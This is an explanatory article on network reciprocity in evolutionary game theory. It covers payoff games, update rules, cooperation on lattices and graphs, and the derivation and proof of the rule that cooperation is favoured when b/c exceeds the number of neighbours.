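# Network reciprocity: how network structure and unequal connectivity affect the evolution of cooperation and fairness

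## Games, networks and evolutionary dynamics

Network reciprocity is the survival of cooperation in a population whose members interact with and learn from only their neighbours on a network. It is studied in evolutionary game theory, which treats the payoffs of a game as reproductive success, so strategies that earn more spread through offspring or imitation. Cooperation has long been a central puzzle for the theory, because a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else, while a defector gives up nothing. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors earn more and cooperation dies out. Theorists have known since the early 1990s that restricting who meets whom can reverse this, and most of the work since then has tried to find out when it does.

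### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs have traditional names. Two cooperators each get the reward R, two defectors each get the punishment P, and when the choices differ the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used the customary numbers (the tables here give the row player's payoff):

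| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

The donation game is a special case with only two parameters. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, and a defector does neither. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, assumes b > c, because otherwise two cooperators would earn less than two defectors and there would be no point in cooperating. With b = 3 and c = 1:

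| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

In the donation game, cooperating costs c whatever the partner does. In the first table it costs 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so no choice of b and c reproduces that game. Most exact results concern the donation game. Simulations often use one parameter instead of two. EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, rescales the payoffs to R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r = c/(b − c) for the donation game. Other simulations set R = 1 and P = S = 0 and vary only T. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating and defecting give the same payoff against a defector.

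The snowdrift game is a milder dilemma. Two drivers sit on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road, and each can shovel or stay in the car. A clear road is worth b to each driver, and the work costs c, which the two share if both shovel. With b = 4 and c = 2:

| | Partner shovels | Partner stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | R = 3 | S = 2 |
| Stay put | T = 4 | P = 0 |

The payoff order is now T > R > S > P, and the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other driver does. EvoLudo gives the biological example of cells that make an enzyme to release food. The enzyme takes energy to make, but neighbouring cells can eat the food without making it. A cell that finds no one to exploit is better off making the enzyme itself, so cooperators survive even without a network. If a share x of a well-mixed population shovels, a shoveller earns 3x + 2(1 − x) on average and a driver who stays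 put earns 4x. The two payoffs are equal at x = 2/3, and the population settles there.

### Why defectors win in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose that N individuals play the donation game and i of them cooperate. The average payoffs per encounter are then

cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

defector: bi/(N − 1)

A defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are. The first term is the cost that the defector avoids. The small second term arises because cooperators cannot help themselves, so each has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. With b = 3, c = 1 and 50 cooperators among 100 individuals, cooperators average 0.48 and defectors 1.52.

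The population's average payoff is (b − c)i/N, which is highest when everyone cooperates and zero when nobody does. But selection pushes i down at every point and so, as Nowak points out, steadily lowers the population's average fitness. Theorists measure any effect of structure against this baseline.

### Networks

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes and the links between them. Each node holds one individual. Two linked individuals can usually both play the game with each other and adopt each other's strategies. Some models use separate networks for playing and for adopting strategies, but the standard ones use a single network that does not change while strategies spread.

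The degree of a node, k, is its number of neighbours. In a regular network every node has the same degree. A ring in which each individual has a neighbour on either side is regular with k = 2. A square lattice has k = 4, or k = 8 if diagonal neighbours count. A network with randomly drawn links is also regular if every node has the same number of them. The complete network, which links everyone to everyone, is the well-mixed population.

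Real social networks have degree heterogeneity, meaning that some people have many more contacts than others. A hub is a node with far more neighbours than the average. The simplest example is the star, in which one hub is linked to all the other nodes and those nodes have no other links. In a scale-free network, the degrees follow a power law. The usual way to build one is preferential attachment, in which the network grows one node at a time and each new node links to m existing nodes, favouring those that already have many links. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) built their scale-free networks this way in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*. The share of nodes with degree k is then 2m²/k³, for k of at least m, and the average degree is 2m. If m = 2, the average node has four neighbours, but about 1% of nodes have 20 or more and account for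 about a tenth of all link ends, whereas a bell curve would have practically no such nodes.

### Fitness, selection strength and copying

On a network, a cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. These payoffs are summed over all neighbours. Some models instead divide by the number of neighbours, which makes a large difference when degrees vary. On a square lattice, where k = 4, with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 and a defector with one earns 3.

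Fitness is what decides an individual's chance of being copied. A common formula is

fitness = 1 − δ + δ × payoff

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the selection strength. At δ = 1 fitness is simply the payoff, and the defector in the example is 50% more likely to be copied than the cooperator (3 against 2). At δ = 0.01 the two have fitness 1.02 and 1.01, a difference of about 1%. The biological case for weak selection, as Ohtsuki and colleagues put it, is that many things affect an individual's success and the game is only one of them.

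Weak selection also makes the mathematics easier. At δ = 0 strategies spread by chance alone, which is a fully understood process, and weak selection disturbs it only slightly. For arbitrary selection strengths the computation grows exponentially with population size, and Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) note in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that it is feasible only on special structures such as stars. The linear formula also breaks down under strong selection. A cooperator on the lattice with four defecting neighbours earns −4, and a negative number cannot serve as a chance of being copied. Some models therefore use an exponential function of the payoff, which agrees with the linear formula when selection is weak.

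The update rule specifies who copies whom. Four rules account for most of the literature:

- Death-birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty node with chances proportional to their fitness.
- Birth-death: an individual reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Imitation: a random individual either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness. Its own fitness counts in the comparison.
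- Pairwise comparison: a random individual looks at one random neighbour and copies that neighbour with a probability that rises with the neighbour's advantage in payoff.

Births and deaths in these rules need not be literal. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also interpret the death-birth rule as social learning, in which a person gives up a strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring successful neighbours. The choice between the first three rules hardly matters in a well-mixed population, but on a network it can determine whether selection favours cooperation.

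### Fixation probability

Without mutation, a finite population on a connected network always ends up with the same strategy on every node. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it spreads from a single individual to the whole population. The natural baseline is a neutral strategy, which has no effect on fitness. Hauert explains in *Evolutionary Dynamics* that its fixation probability in a well-mixed population of N individuals is 1/N, because the whole population eventually descends from one individual and each of the N is equally likely to be that one.

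On a network with hubs, a neutral strategy's chance of taking over depends on where it starts. On a star under death-birth updating, a neutral strategy that starts at the hub takes over with probability one half, because every outer node that dies must copy the hub. Under birth-death updating, the outer nodes' offspring keep replacing the hub, so with 100 outer nodes the chance is only about one in 10,000. Wang and colleagues cite a general result that if the starting position is uniformly random, the average chance is exactly 1/N on any network of N nodes.

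"Selection favours cooperation" has two meanings. Wang and colleagues use it to mean that a single cooperator among defectors takes over with probability above 1/N. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) uses it to mean that a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a single defector among cooperators. For the well-mixed donation game with N = 100, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula of Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues gives a fixation probability of about 0.6% for a lone cooperator and 1.6% for a lone defector, compared with 1% under neutrality. Selection therefore does not favour cooperation under either definition.

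For the donation game on large regular networks under weak selection, the two tests also give the same answer, but for other games they can differ. They can differ, for example, when the same two players repeat the first table's game several times and constant defection competes with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In a large well-mixed population under weak selection, tit-for-tat has a higher fixation probability than constant defection if the pair meets for more than 2.5 rounds on average, but its fixation probability exceeds the neutral value of 1/N only above 3 rounds. Between 2.5 and 3 rounds, both strategies have fixation probabilities below 1/N.

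Many simulations report neither quantity. When selection is stronger, cooperators and defectors can coexist for a very long time, so the natural measure is the share of cooperators. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference on a lattice of 100 by 100 nodes with R = 1, T = 1.7 and P = S = 0. At a selection strength of 0.01, the pattern looks like random drift and one strategy soon takes over, while at 0.1 both persist. The threshold for fixation under weak selection and the level of cooperation under strong selection measure different things, so a network that does well on one need not do well on the other.

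### Where the name comes from

The term "network reciprocity" comes from Nowak's 2006 review in *Science*, which sorted explanations of cooperation into five mechanisms and gave each a simple rule:

| Mechanism | What sustains cooperation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Helper and recipient are relatives | relatedness > c/b |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet again | chance of another meeting > c/b |
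| Indirect reciprocity | Helpers earn a good reputation | chance of knowing someone's reputation > c/b |
| Network reciprocity | Cooperators cluster on a network | b/c > average number of neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + (largest group size / number of groups) |

Nowak introduced the term "network reciprocity" to generalise "spatial reciprocity", the older name for the same effect on lattices. The condition in the table holds only for certain networks and update rules.

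Direct reciprocity requires players to remember what a partner did last time. If w is the chance of another round, two tit-for-tat players each earn (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, while a constant defector who meets one of them earns b once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat is stable against constant defection if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must exceed one in three. The condition for indirect reciprocity is the same, except that the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation replaces w. Indirect reciprocity also demands more of the players, who must keep track of people they have never dealt with.

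Network reciprocity requires no memory, reward or punishment. Cooperators help all their neighbours, including defectors, who help nobody. Cooperators benefit only because strategies spread locally, which makes their neighbours more likely than average to be cooperators too. "Reciprocity" is therefore a slightly misleading word, and Nowak, Tarnita and Antal suggested "spatial selection" for the clustering mechanism. Of the mechanisms in the table, kin selection may be the most similar. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping if b/c exceeds one divided by the relatedness of the two individuals. Ohtsuki and colleagues remarked that the number of neighbours plays the same part on a network as one divided by relatedness, since the fewer neighbours an individual has, the more closely its fate depends on theirs.

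## Clusters of cooperators on lattices

The political scientist Robert Axelrod put the prisoner's dilemma on a grid in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The player in each cell played a repeated game against four neighbours, then copied the strategy of the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Axelrod used the grid mainly to keep defectors from escaping retaliation. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May removed the repetition. The players in their *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* had no memory and could not retaliate, yet cooperators survived. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, remark that Axelrod's results already suggested this, because his repeated games lasted only 1.5 rounds on average.

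### Nowak and May's model

Every cell of a large square lattice holds a cooperator or a defector. Each player plays one round against each of the eight surrounding cells (a chess king's moves) and one against itself. The payoffs are R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, so b, which lies between 1 and 2, measures the temptation to defect. A cooperator's score is therefore the number of cooperators in the 3 by 3 square centred on it, itself included, and a defector's score is b times the number of cooperators among its eight neighbours. All cells then update simultaneously, each taking the strategy of the highest scorer in its 3 by 3 square. This rule is deterministic, so only the starting pattern can involve chance.

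A lone cooperator earns 1, from playing itself, and its neighbours earn b, so it disappears at once. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator earns 4, while a defector outside touches at most two of them and earns at most 2b. If b is below 2, every defector around the block copies a cooperator and the block becomes 4 by 4. Its sides can then advance as straight fronts, where each cooperator earns 6 and the defector opposite earns 3b.

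A lone defector among cooperators earns 8b, the highest score possible, and takes all eight neighbouring cells, forming a 3 by 3 block of defectors. The defector in the middle then earns nothing, and only those on the edge still profit. A defector at a corner touches five cooperators and earns 5b. The cooperators it threatens can also copy a cooperator further out, which has only cooperators around it and earns 9. The corner therefore advances if b is above 1.8.

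| Contest | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Scores at b = 1.9 | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 block of cooperators | 4 | 2b | 4 against 3.8 | Cooperators if b < 2 |
| Straight front | 6 | 3b | 6 against 5.7 | Cooperators if b < 2 |
| Corner of a block of defectors | 9 | 5b | 9 against 9.5 | Defectors if b > 1.8 |

When a defector's payoff from exploiting a cooperator is between 1.8 and 2 times the payoff from mutual cooperation, cooperators win along straight boundaries and defectors win at corners, so clusters of both kinds keep growing, colliding and breaking up. Nowak and May found that the share of cooperators nevertheless settles at about 32% (0.3178) from most starting patterns, including a single defector among cooperators, whereas it would fall to zero in a well-mixed population.

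The exact numbers depend on the odd assumption that players also play against themselves. Nowak's chapter *Spatial Games* (2006) drops it. The payoff comparison is then 5b against 8 at a corner and 3b against 5 along a front, so both kinds of cluster grow only if b lies between 1.6 and about 1.67, a range one third as wide as before. Within this range, about 30% of players cooperate. A 2 by 2 block of cooperators no longer survives, but a 3 by 3 block does and expands along its sides. Below the range cooperators dominate, with lines of defectors running between them, and above it they survive in a few frozen clusters.

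Setting S = P = 0 matters more, because it makes this the mildest possible prisoner's dilemma. For general payoffs with R = 1 and P = 0, a cooperator on a straight front earns 5 + 3S and the defector opposite earns 3T, so the front advances if T < S + 5/3. EvoLudo gives the same expression as roughly the limit for clusters to survive under deterministic copying. In the donation game the condition becomes b > 4c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a front cooperator earns 7 and the defector opposite earns 9, so the cooperators retreat.

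### Does the result need a global clock?

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that players in nature rarely act in unison. Their simulations started with one defector at the centre of a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators. Updating all cells together reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical patterns. When the cells updated one at a time, in random order, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance reported the same outcome from any start with at least one defector.

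The payoffs at the boundary explain why. Along a straight front at b = 1.9, cooperators earn 6 and defectors earn 5.7. If all cells update together, a whole row of defectors turns cooperative and the front stays straight. If cells update one at a time, a single defector turns first and juts out from the front. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three and earn 7.6, while its best-paid cooperating neighbours earn 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next update. Nowak states the general rule that randomness breaks up straight boundaries and that irregular boundaries favour defectors.

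Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied to Huberman and Glance and extended the reply in a companion paper, *More Spatial Games*. They varied both the timing and the certainty of copying. According to Nowak and Sigmund, they let each player in a neighbourhood take over the cell with a chance proportional to its score raised to a power m. At m = 0 scores do not matter. At m = 1 the chances are proportional to the scores, so 6 beats 5.7 only 51% of the time. As m grows without limit, the rule approaches the original one, in which 6 always beats 5.7. Huberman and Glance were right about high temptation under best-neighbour copying. But over large parts of the remaining range, cooperators persisted whether cells updated all at once or one at a time, and at m = 1 they persisted for more values of b when cells updated one at a time.

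Huberman and Glance's objection was right about the 32% constant and the kaleidoscopic patterns, which depend on synchronous updating, but it did not justify their wider doubt about territory and cooperation. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, later repeated the comparison of synchronous and asynchronous updating over a much wider set of games. Under best-neighbour copying, timing mattered mainly where T was above about 1.67 and S was below about 0.3, a region that includes the game Huberman and Glance had picked.

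The reply acknowledged that cooperators persist only in a small range at m = 1, because a cooperator deep inside a cluster scores highly but has no defectors nearby to convert. Cooperators can die out while scoring higher on average than defectors, since only the scores at the boundary affect which strategy spreads. They do much better if cells around low-scoring players sometimes stay empty. Defectors then lower the scores around them, and cooperators move into the resulting gaps, even at m = 1 and high temptation.

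### Random error in copying

Simulations of this kind now mostly update one player at a time, and Wang and colleagues trace the practice to Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. Their rule is a form of pairwise comparison, which is less demanding than copying the best of nine. Player X copies a random neighbour Y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(payoff of Y − payoff of X)/K))

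where K is the amount of noise. If Y earns 0.3 less than X, X still copies it 5% of the time at K = 0.1 and 35% of the time at K = 0.5. The payoffs are Nowak and May's, with self-play, at first on a lattice with four neighbours.

Noise changes both ends of the range. Under the deterministic rule with four neighbours, small groups of defectors stay in fixed positions whenever b is between 1 and 4/3, and their number depends on the starting arrangement. With noise, the groups wander, merge when they meet, and sometimes vanish. For b close enough to 1 they all vanish, leaving only cooperators. At K = 0.5 this happens below b = 1.27.

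Cooperators die out when the temptation b is high. On the four-neighbour lattice, the limit is b = 1.85 at noise level K = 0.1 and 1.66 at K = 0.5. With eight neighbours, it is below 1.4 at every noise level that Szabó and Tőke tried, compared with 2 in the deterministic model. Defection therefore takes over across the whole range from 1.8 to 2, where Nowak and May found 32% cooperators. At intermediate temptation, the two strategies coexist. For example, 51.5% of players on the four-neighbour lattice cooperate at b = 1.4 and K = 0.1.

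Szabó and Tőke also tried to calculate these curves without simulation. Pair approximation, which tracks only neighbouring pairs, was clearly inaccurate at K = 0.1, while approximations based on groups of four to six cells came close. None worked near the thresholds, where a strategy's survival depends on a few scattered colonies.

### The snowdrift game

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that lattices often reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. Until then it was natural to expect lattices to help cooperators in any social dilemma, and most of all in this one, where cooperators survive even without structure. They set R = 1, P = 0 and S = 2 − T, so that a share 2 − T of a well-mixed population cooperates. (The previous section's example corresponds to T = 4/3.) On a lattice with eight neighbours, the share was higher than this for low T and lower for medium and high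 T.

This happens because the best reply in the snowdrift game is to do the opposite of one's neighbour. With T = 1.7 and S = 0.3, a well-mixed population would have 30% cooperators. On the lattice, without self-play, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 and each of its neighbours earns 1.7, so cooperation spreads. Two cooperators side by side each earn 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The defectors alongside the pair touch both cooperators and earn 3.4, so they keep defecting. The defectors beyond its two ends touch only one cooperator and earn 1.7, so they switch, and the pair grows lengthwise into a thread. EvoLudo contrasts these threads, which are nearly all boundary, with the compact clusters of the prisoner's dilemma, which have a short boundary with defectors.

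At T = 1.8, a lone cooperator on the lattice cannot even begin to form a cluster. It earns 1.6 in total, but each adjacent defector it competes with earns 1.8 from it. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, a rare cooperator earns 0.2 from each encounter while nearly all defectors earn nothing, so cooperators spread until they make up 20% of the population.

The effect can be large. In an EvoLudo example, players have a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed strategy. When all players on a lattice update at once, they evolve to cooperate about 10% of the time, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population. When they update one at a time, the lattice raises cooperation instead.

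In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had reported that a lattice lowers the share of hawks in the hawk–dove game. That game has the same payoff order as the snowdrift game, with hawks as defectors, so their result also pointed the opposite way from Hauert and Doebeli's. Roca and colleagues doubted that the payoffs alone could explain the difference, because Nowak and May's game, with S = P = 0, lies exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, and the payoffs change continuously across that border. But the studies used different copying rules. Nowak and May, like Killingback and Doebeli, let players copy their best neighbour. In Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, a player compared itself with one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

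### Across games and copying rules

To separate the effect of the game from that of the rule, Roca and colleagues fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2. This range covers four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the harmony game and the stag hunt. In the harmony game, cooperating is always the better choice, so everybody ends up cooperating. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to do the same as the partner. In a well-mixed stag hunt, cooperation takes over if the starting share of cooperators exceeds S/(S + T − 1), and otherwise dies out. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, the threshold is 60%.

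They ran each game from a start of 50% cooperators on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours. On the lattices with six and eight neighbours the effect of the structure, averaged over each game's range of payoffs, was:

| Game | Copy the best neighbour | Compare with one random neighbour, copy only if it earns more | Copy anyone nearby, or oneself, in proportion to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
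| Stag hunt | Almost full cooperation | Large rise | Smaller rise |
| Snowdrift | Rise | Fall | Little effect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Rise | Almost none | Little effect |

The stag hunt is the only one of these games in which lattices promote cooperation under every update rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, they do so noticeably only when players copy their best neighbour without error. An earlier survey by Hauert concluded that the benefit hardly depended on the rule, but Roca and colleagues found that its simulations with random copying needed to run more than ten times longer to reach a steady state.

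This is compatible with Szabó and Tőke's result that cooperators survive noisy copying. Szabó and Tőke kept S = P = 0 throughout, while Roca and colleagues averaged over the whole range of S down to −1, where each defecting neighbour greatly reduces a cooperator's payoff. The lattice helps cooperators in a thin strip of prisoner's dilemmas next to the snowdrift border. Much of the literature uses games in that strip because a single parameter is convenient, so its results make lattices look more helpful than they are in most prisoner's dilemmas.

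Roca and colleagues also ran every game on random networks in which each node had the same number of neighbours as on the lattice, which separates the effect of spatial layout from the effect of having few, fixed neighbours. Lattices and random networks gave similar results with four neighbours, but lattices had a much larger effect with six or eight. The difference comes from the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of the same node are also neighbours of each other. It is zero on the lattice with four neighbours, 0.4 with six and 0.43 with eight, and close to zero on a large random network.

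Triangles of this kind make it easier for cooperators to support one another inside a compact group, and longer-range links do little to weaken this effect. Roca and colleagues randomly rewired about 1% of the links in the eight-neighbour lattice, which greatly shortens distances across the network but leaves most triangles intact. The final levels of cooperation were practically the same.

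## The rule for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours

Simulations on lattices give a different answer for each combination of payoffs, noise and copying rule. In 2006 Ohtsuki and colleagues found a general condition for the donation game. If selection is weak, updating follows the death-birth rule and the population is much larger than the number of neighbours k, then selection favours cooperation when

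b/c > k

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators therefore have the advantage on a ring (k = 2) but not on a square lattice (k = 4).

Direct calculation is infeasible on most networks because the descendants of a lone cooperator usually split into many separate groups, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous. The derivation instead uses the average number of cooperating neighbours that a cooperator has and the average number that a defector has.

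### Two rivals for an empty site

Under death-birth updating, the k neighbours of a dead individual compete for its site. The competition matters only if they include both cooperators and defectors. A cooperator and a defector that both border the site each have k − 1 other neighbours.

Write q(X|Y) for the chance that a neighbour of a Y player is an X player, with C for cooperators and D for defectors. The cooperator then has on average (k − 1)q(C|C) cooperators among its other neighbours, and the defector has (k − 1)q(C|D). Their payoffs are

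cooperator: b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck

defector: b(k − 1)q(C|D)

The cooperator pays c for all k neighbours, including the one that has just died. Any benefit from the dead neighbour is missing from both lines because it cancels out. If that neighbour cooperated, both rivals received b from it, and if it defected, neither did. The cooperator's lead is therefore

b(k − 1)(q(C|C) − q(C|D)) − ck

If cooperators had no more cooperating neighbours than defectors, the payoff difference between them would be −ck and cooperators would always lose. The remaining task is to find how many more they have.

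### Pair approximation

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule using pair approximation. This method tracks how often two linked individuals are both cooperators, both defectors or one of each, and ignores all larger patterns. It assumes that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability q(C|C) regardless of who the cooperator's other neighbours are, so individuals two steps apart influence each other only through the individual between them.

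Wang and colleagues say the method requires an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and no triangles. In a triangle, an individual's two neighbours are also linked to each other, so their strategies depend on each other directly. Strictly, the method suits only an infinite tree, whose branches never rejoin. A large random regular network comes close because nearly all its loops are long.

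Under these assumptions, two numbers describe the whole population: the share of cooperators, x, and the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, q(C|C). A cooperator's neighbour defects with probability 1 − q(C|C). Every link from a cooperator to a defector is also a link from a defector to a cooperator, so (1 − x)q(C|D) = x(1 − q(C|C)), where q(C|D) is the probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates. For example, if half the population cooperates and two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, then one third of a defector's neighbours cooperate.

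### Why neighbourhoods settle first

When δ = 0, payoffs have no effect. A cooperator's offspring is then as likely to replace a defector as a defector's offspring is to replace a cooperator, because both events happen across the same links. The share of cooperators therefore has no tendency to rise or fall. It only drifts at random, and slowly if the population is large. Weak selection adds a small tendency, proportional to δ.

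Neighbourhoods change much faster than x. Every replacement places a copy next to its original, whether or not payoffs matter, so q(C|C) changes at a rate that does not depend on δ. By the time x has changed noticeably, q(C|C) has already reached the value that corresponds to the current x. Weak selection therefore makes the problem solvable, because one can work out the neighbourhoods with x held fixed and payoffs ignored, then bring the payoffs back.

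### One extra cooperating neighbour

The settled value follows from counting links between cooperators. New ones form when a defector dies and a cooperator's offspring takes its site. The newcomer's parent is a neighbour that cooperates. The other k − 1 neighbours were neighbours of the dead defector, so on average (k − 1)q(C|D) of them cooperate. The number of cooperator–cooperator links therefore rises by 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) on average.

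Such links disappear when a cooperator dies and a defector's offspring takes the site. Here the parent is a defector, and the other k − 1 neighbours used to surround a cooperator, so the population loses (k − 1)q(C|C) links. Without selection the gains and losses happen equally often. They balance when 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) = (k − 1)q(C|C), or

(k − 1)(q(C|C) − q(C|D)) = 1

On average, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, because of the parent. The cooperator's lead is therefore b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

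The extra neighbour is worth b however large the neighbourhood is, while the cost of cooperating grows with every neighbour. That is why cooperation does better on networks with few links. The size of the lead also does not depend on how common cooperators are, as an example with k = 4 and c = 1 shows:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators among the three other neighbours (cooperator; defector) | Payoffs at b = 3 (cooperator; defector) | Payoffs at b = 5 (cooperator; defector) |
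|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2; 0.2 | −0.4; 0.6 | 2; 1 |
| 50% | 2; 1 | 2; 3 | 6; 5 |
| 90% | 2.8; 1.8 | 4.4; 5.4 | 10; 9 |

At b = 3 the defector is always ahead by 1, and at b = 5 the cooperator is.

Converting this lead into a fixation probability requires one more approximation, which treats x as a continuous quantity that changes at random with a slight bias. For the donation game, the general formula of Ohtsuki and colleagues then gives a fixation probability of about 1/N + δ(b − ck)/2 for a lone cooperator and 1/N − δ(b − ck)/2 for a lone defector. With N = 100, δ = 0.01, k = 4 and c = 1, a lone cooperator takes over about 1.5% of the time at b = 5 and 0.5% of the time at b = 3, compared with 1% for a neutral strategy.

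An older model by van Baalen and Rand, in which some sites are empty, had implied a different threshold, b/c > k²/(k − 1), or 5.3 for k = 4. Ohtsuki and colleagues were not surprised by the difference, because the older condition describes when a few cooperators can begin to increase among defectors, whereas a fixation probability covers the whole process until the last defector disappears.

In real social networks, many people have far more contacts than any plausible b/c, but Ohtsuki and colleagues argued that only a few of those contacts are strong, so the effective k could be small enough for the rule to favour cooperation. They also proposed testing the rule on people. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* reported experiments in which cooperation stayed high when the benefit exceeded the number of neighbours.

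### The ring, worked directly

No approximation of neighbourhoods is necessary on a ring, where k = 2. The descendants of a lone cooperator always form one unbroken row, so only the two ends of the row matter. Near one end, well away from the other, the payoffs are:

| | Second-last cooperator | Last cooperator | First defector | Second defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |
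| With b = 3, c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the first defector dies, the last cooperator competes with the second defector for the site, and its payoff is higher by b − 2c. If the last cooperator dies, the second-last cooperator competes with the first defector, and its payoff is higher by (2b − 2c) − b, which is also b − 2c. Any other death along this stretch changes nothing, because both neighbours have the dead individual's strategy. The row therefore tends to grow if b/c > 2.

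The last cooperator gets a much lower payoff than the defector next to it, 1 against 3 in the example. This doesn't harm cooperation under death-birth updating, because two adjacent individuals never compete for the same site. The outcome can be quite different under rules that make them compete.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, also worked out the exact condition for rings of any size above four:

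b/c > 2 + 4/(N − 4)

The extra term reflects the stages when the row of cooperators or the row of defectors is very short. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation on any ring of more than eight individuals. At N = 100, the threshold for b/c is 2.04.

The ring is also one of the few networks where strong selection can be analysed mathematically. When fitness equals payoff and the ring is large, selection favours cooperation if R(R + S) > P(T + P). A prisoner's dilemma with T = 11, R = 10, P = 2 and S = 1 meets this condition, since 110 > 26. The result does not apply to the donation game, because some of that game's payoffs are negative.

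### What the simulations found

For other networks, Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the rule with simulations. They used five types:

- rings in which each individual has links to its k/2 nearest neighbours on either side;
- triangular, hexagonal and square lattices;
- random regular networks;
- random networks in which only the average number of links is fixed;
- scale-free networks.

The average number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 10, and the populations had 100 or 500 members. Each run started with a single cooperator placed at random and ended when either cooperators or defectors had disappeared. Selection strength was 0.01. For each combination of network and b/c, Ohtsuki and colleagues counted how many of a million runs ended in full cooperation. They drew a new network every thousand runs so that no single unusual network could distort the result.

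The effect is small, so measuring it takes many runs. At N = 100, raising b by one unit of c changes the fixation probability by about half a percentage point. With a million runs, the sampling error is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The fixation probability rose above 1/N at a b/c ratio close to k on all five types of network, including lattices full of triangles. But the crossing point tended to lie slightly above k, so Ohtsuki and colleagues concluded that b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient. The fit was worst on the random and scale-free networks with an average of ten neighbours. This is expected, because the derivation assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours and that this number is much smaller than N. The fit was better at N = 500 than at N = 100. On the uneven networks, k stands for the average number of neighbours. The derivation does not cover this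 case, so the rule may not hold on every uneven network.

Stollmeier (2017) published a replication of the paper, with code, in *ReScience*, a journal for replications of computational research.

### From approximation to proof

The rule agreed well with simulations, but that left open whether it was exact for large regular networks or only close. In *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, Chen (2013) proved that it is exact. He called the 2006 argument "clever, but nonrigorous", and his own proof does not use pair approximation. The proof starts from copying without selection, known in mathematics as the voter model, and calculates how weak selection changes the chance that each strategy takes over.

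Chen showed that, for fixed b, c and k, weak selection favours cooperation if b/c > k and opposes it if b/c < k on every sufficiently large network where everyone has k neighbours. The result holds for any number of initial cooperators placed at random. In smaller populations the threshold is somewhat higher than k. For ten neighbours, Chen's formula puts it at about 12.3 with 100 individuals and 10.4 with 500, which fits the pattern in the simulations.

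The proof assumes weak selection, meaning that δ is sufficiently small. How small δ must be depends on the network, so the proof does not guarantee that the rule holds for a given δ on ever larger networks.

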